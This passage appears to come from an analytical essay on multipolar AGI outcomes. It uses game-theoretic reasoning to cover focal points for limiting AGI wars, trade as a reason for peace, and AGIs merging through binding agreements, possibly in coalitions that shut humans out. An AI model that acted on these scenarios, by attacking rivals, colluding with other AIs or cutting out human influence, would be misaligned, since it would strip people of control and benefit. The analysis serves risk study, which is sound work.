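People often solve this kind of problem with focal points, which are options that stand out to both sides without any discussion. In Goldstein's example, players who win a prize if they all name the same positive number tend to choose 1. Coastlines and the line between nuclear and conventional weapons have similarly helped states limit wars.

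Goldstein fears that AIs and people would lack such focal points because they have little in common. AIs may have no cities or civilians, for example, so the two sides couldn't agree to spare each other's. Two AGIs might find a focal point more easily, since both depend on computers and could agree not to attack each other's data centres. Making AGIs more different from one another, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein propose, could remove some of this common ground.

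Focal points could also help AGIs keep a war limited, a possibility excluded by the LAD model's definition of an attack. Goldstein illustrates the coordination problem with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one side limits itself, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore does better by limiting itself only if it is more than 50 per cent confident that the other will do the same. If two AGIs both limited themselves, they could fight and both survive, which would be a multipolar outcome.

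### Trade as a reason for peace

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that a leader might keep its agreements if it had much to gain from trade. Such agreements could hold even if neither AGI could make binding promises.

Suppose the total value at stake is 1, and the leader is sure to win a war but would lose 0.05 fighting it. War is then worth 0.95 to the leader. If trade between the two AGIs would raise the total value to 1.2, they could agree that the leader gets 1.0 and the laggard gets 0.2. The leader would get less by attacking, so the laggard doesn't have to trust it.

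The benefit has to depend on the laggard's survival. If the leader could seize the laggard's computers and use them to produce 0.15 of the extra 0.2 itself, war would be worth 1.10 to the leader. The laggard could then keep at most 0.10. Trade best protects an AGI that can do something its rival can't copy.

As the leader improves, it may also stop needing the laggard. Once the gain from trade is gone, the laggard must again offer at least 0.95 of the stakes. If the laggard expects this, it may try to strengthen its defences or attack while it is still useful to the leader.

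Monteiro and Debs discuss research suggesting that trade may reinforce peace only when states don't fear that their partners will cut them off. A leader that relied on the laggard for chips, for example, might attack to secure its supply. Goldstein suggests giving AIs property and contract rights to make trade with people easier. Courts that could enforce such contracts might also help AGIs trade with each other, as long as the AGIs couldn't ignore the courts' rulings.

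### When several AGIs act as one

If AGIs can make a binding agreement, they may all survive without remaining independent powers. Two AGIs that merge their resources and follow one plan would count as a multipolar outcome, because neither has disabled the other. But nobody else could set one against the other, and the two would act much like the singleton that Bostrom describes.

The commenter on the draft made this point, and expected the combined goals to be a Pareto optimum of the original ones, meaning that no other plan would be better for one AGI without being worse for another. Many plans meet this condition. For example, an equal division and an 80 to 20 division could both be Pareto optimal. The AGIs' choice would depend partly on their relative power.

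The timing rule would then affect the terms of the agreement instead of deciding who survives. With fighting costs of 0.05, a laggard with no chance of defending itself could expect at most 0.05 of the stakes, while one with a 20 per cent chance of winning could expect between 0.15 and 0.25. A longer lag would help the leader even if it never attacked.

Whether such a merger would be good for people depends on which AGIs take part. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, each AGI has a ten per cent chance of sharing human values. Suppose that ten equally powerful AGIs merge and exactly one has human values. People might then be guaranteed the benefit of a tenth of the resources, whereas if a single AGI won, they would have a ten per cent chance of benefiting from all of them. If a tenth is enough for people to live well, the merger is much safer.

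The other nine AGIs might instead make an agreement that excludes the tenth. People would then get nothing. They would also lose the influence they might have had in a coalition, because the AGIs would no longer need their support after permanently settling their differences.

The number of survivors is also a poor guide to the danger of future wars. Clifton thinks a single dominant power looks preferable at first sight because it leaves fewer opportunities for conflict, but he doesn't consider the question settled. A binding agreement among several AGIs could have the same advantage. If the agreement could fail, though, they might fight again, perhaps with far more powerful weapons than they had when they made peace.
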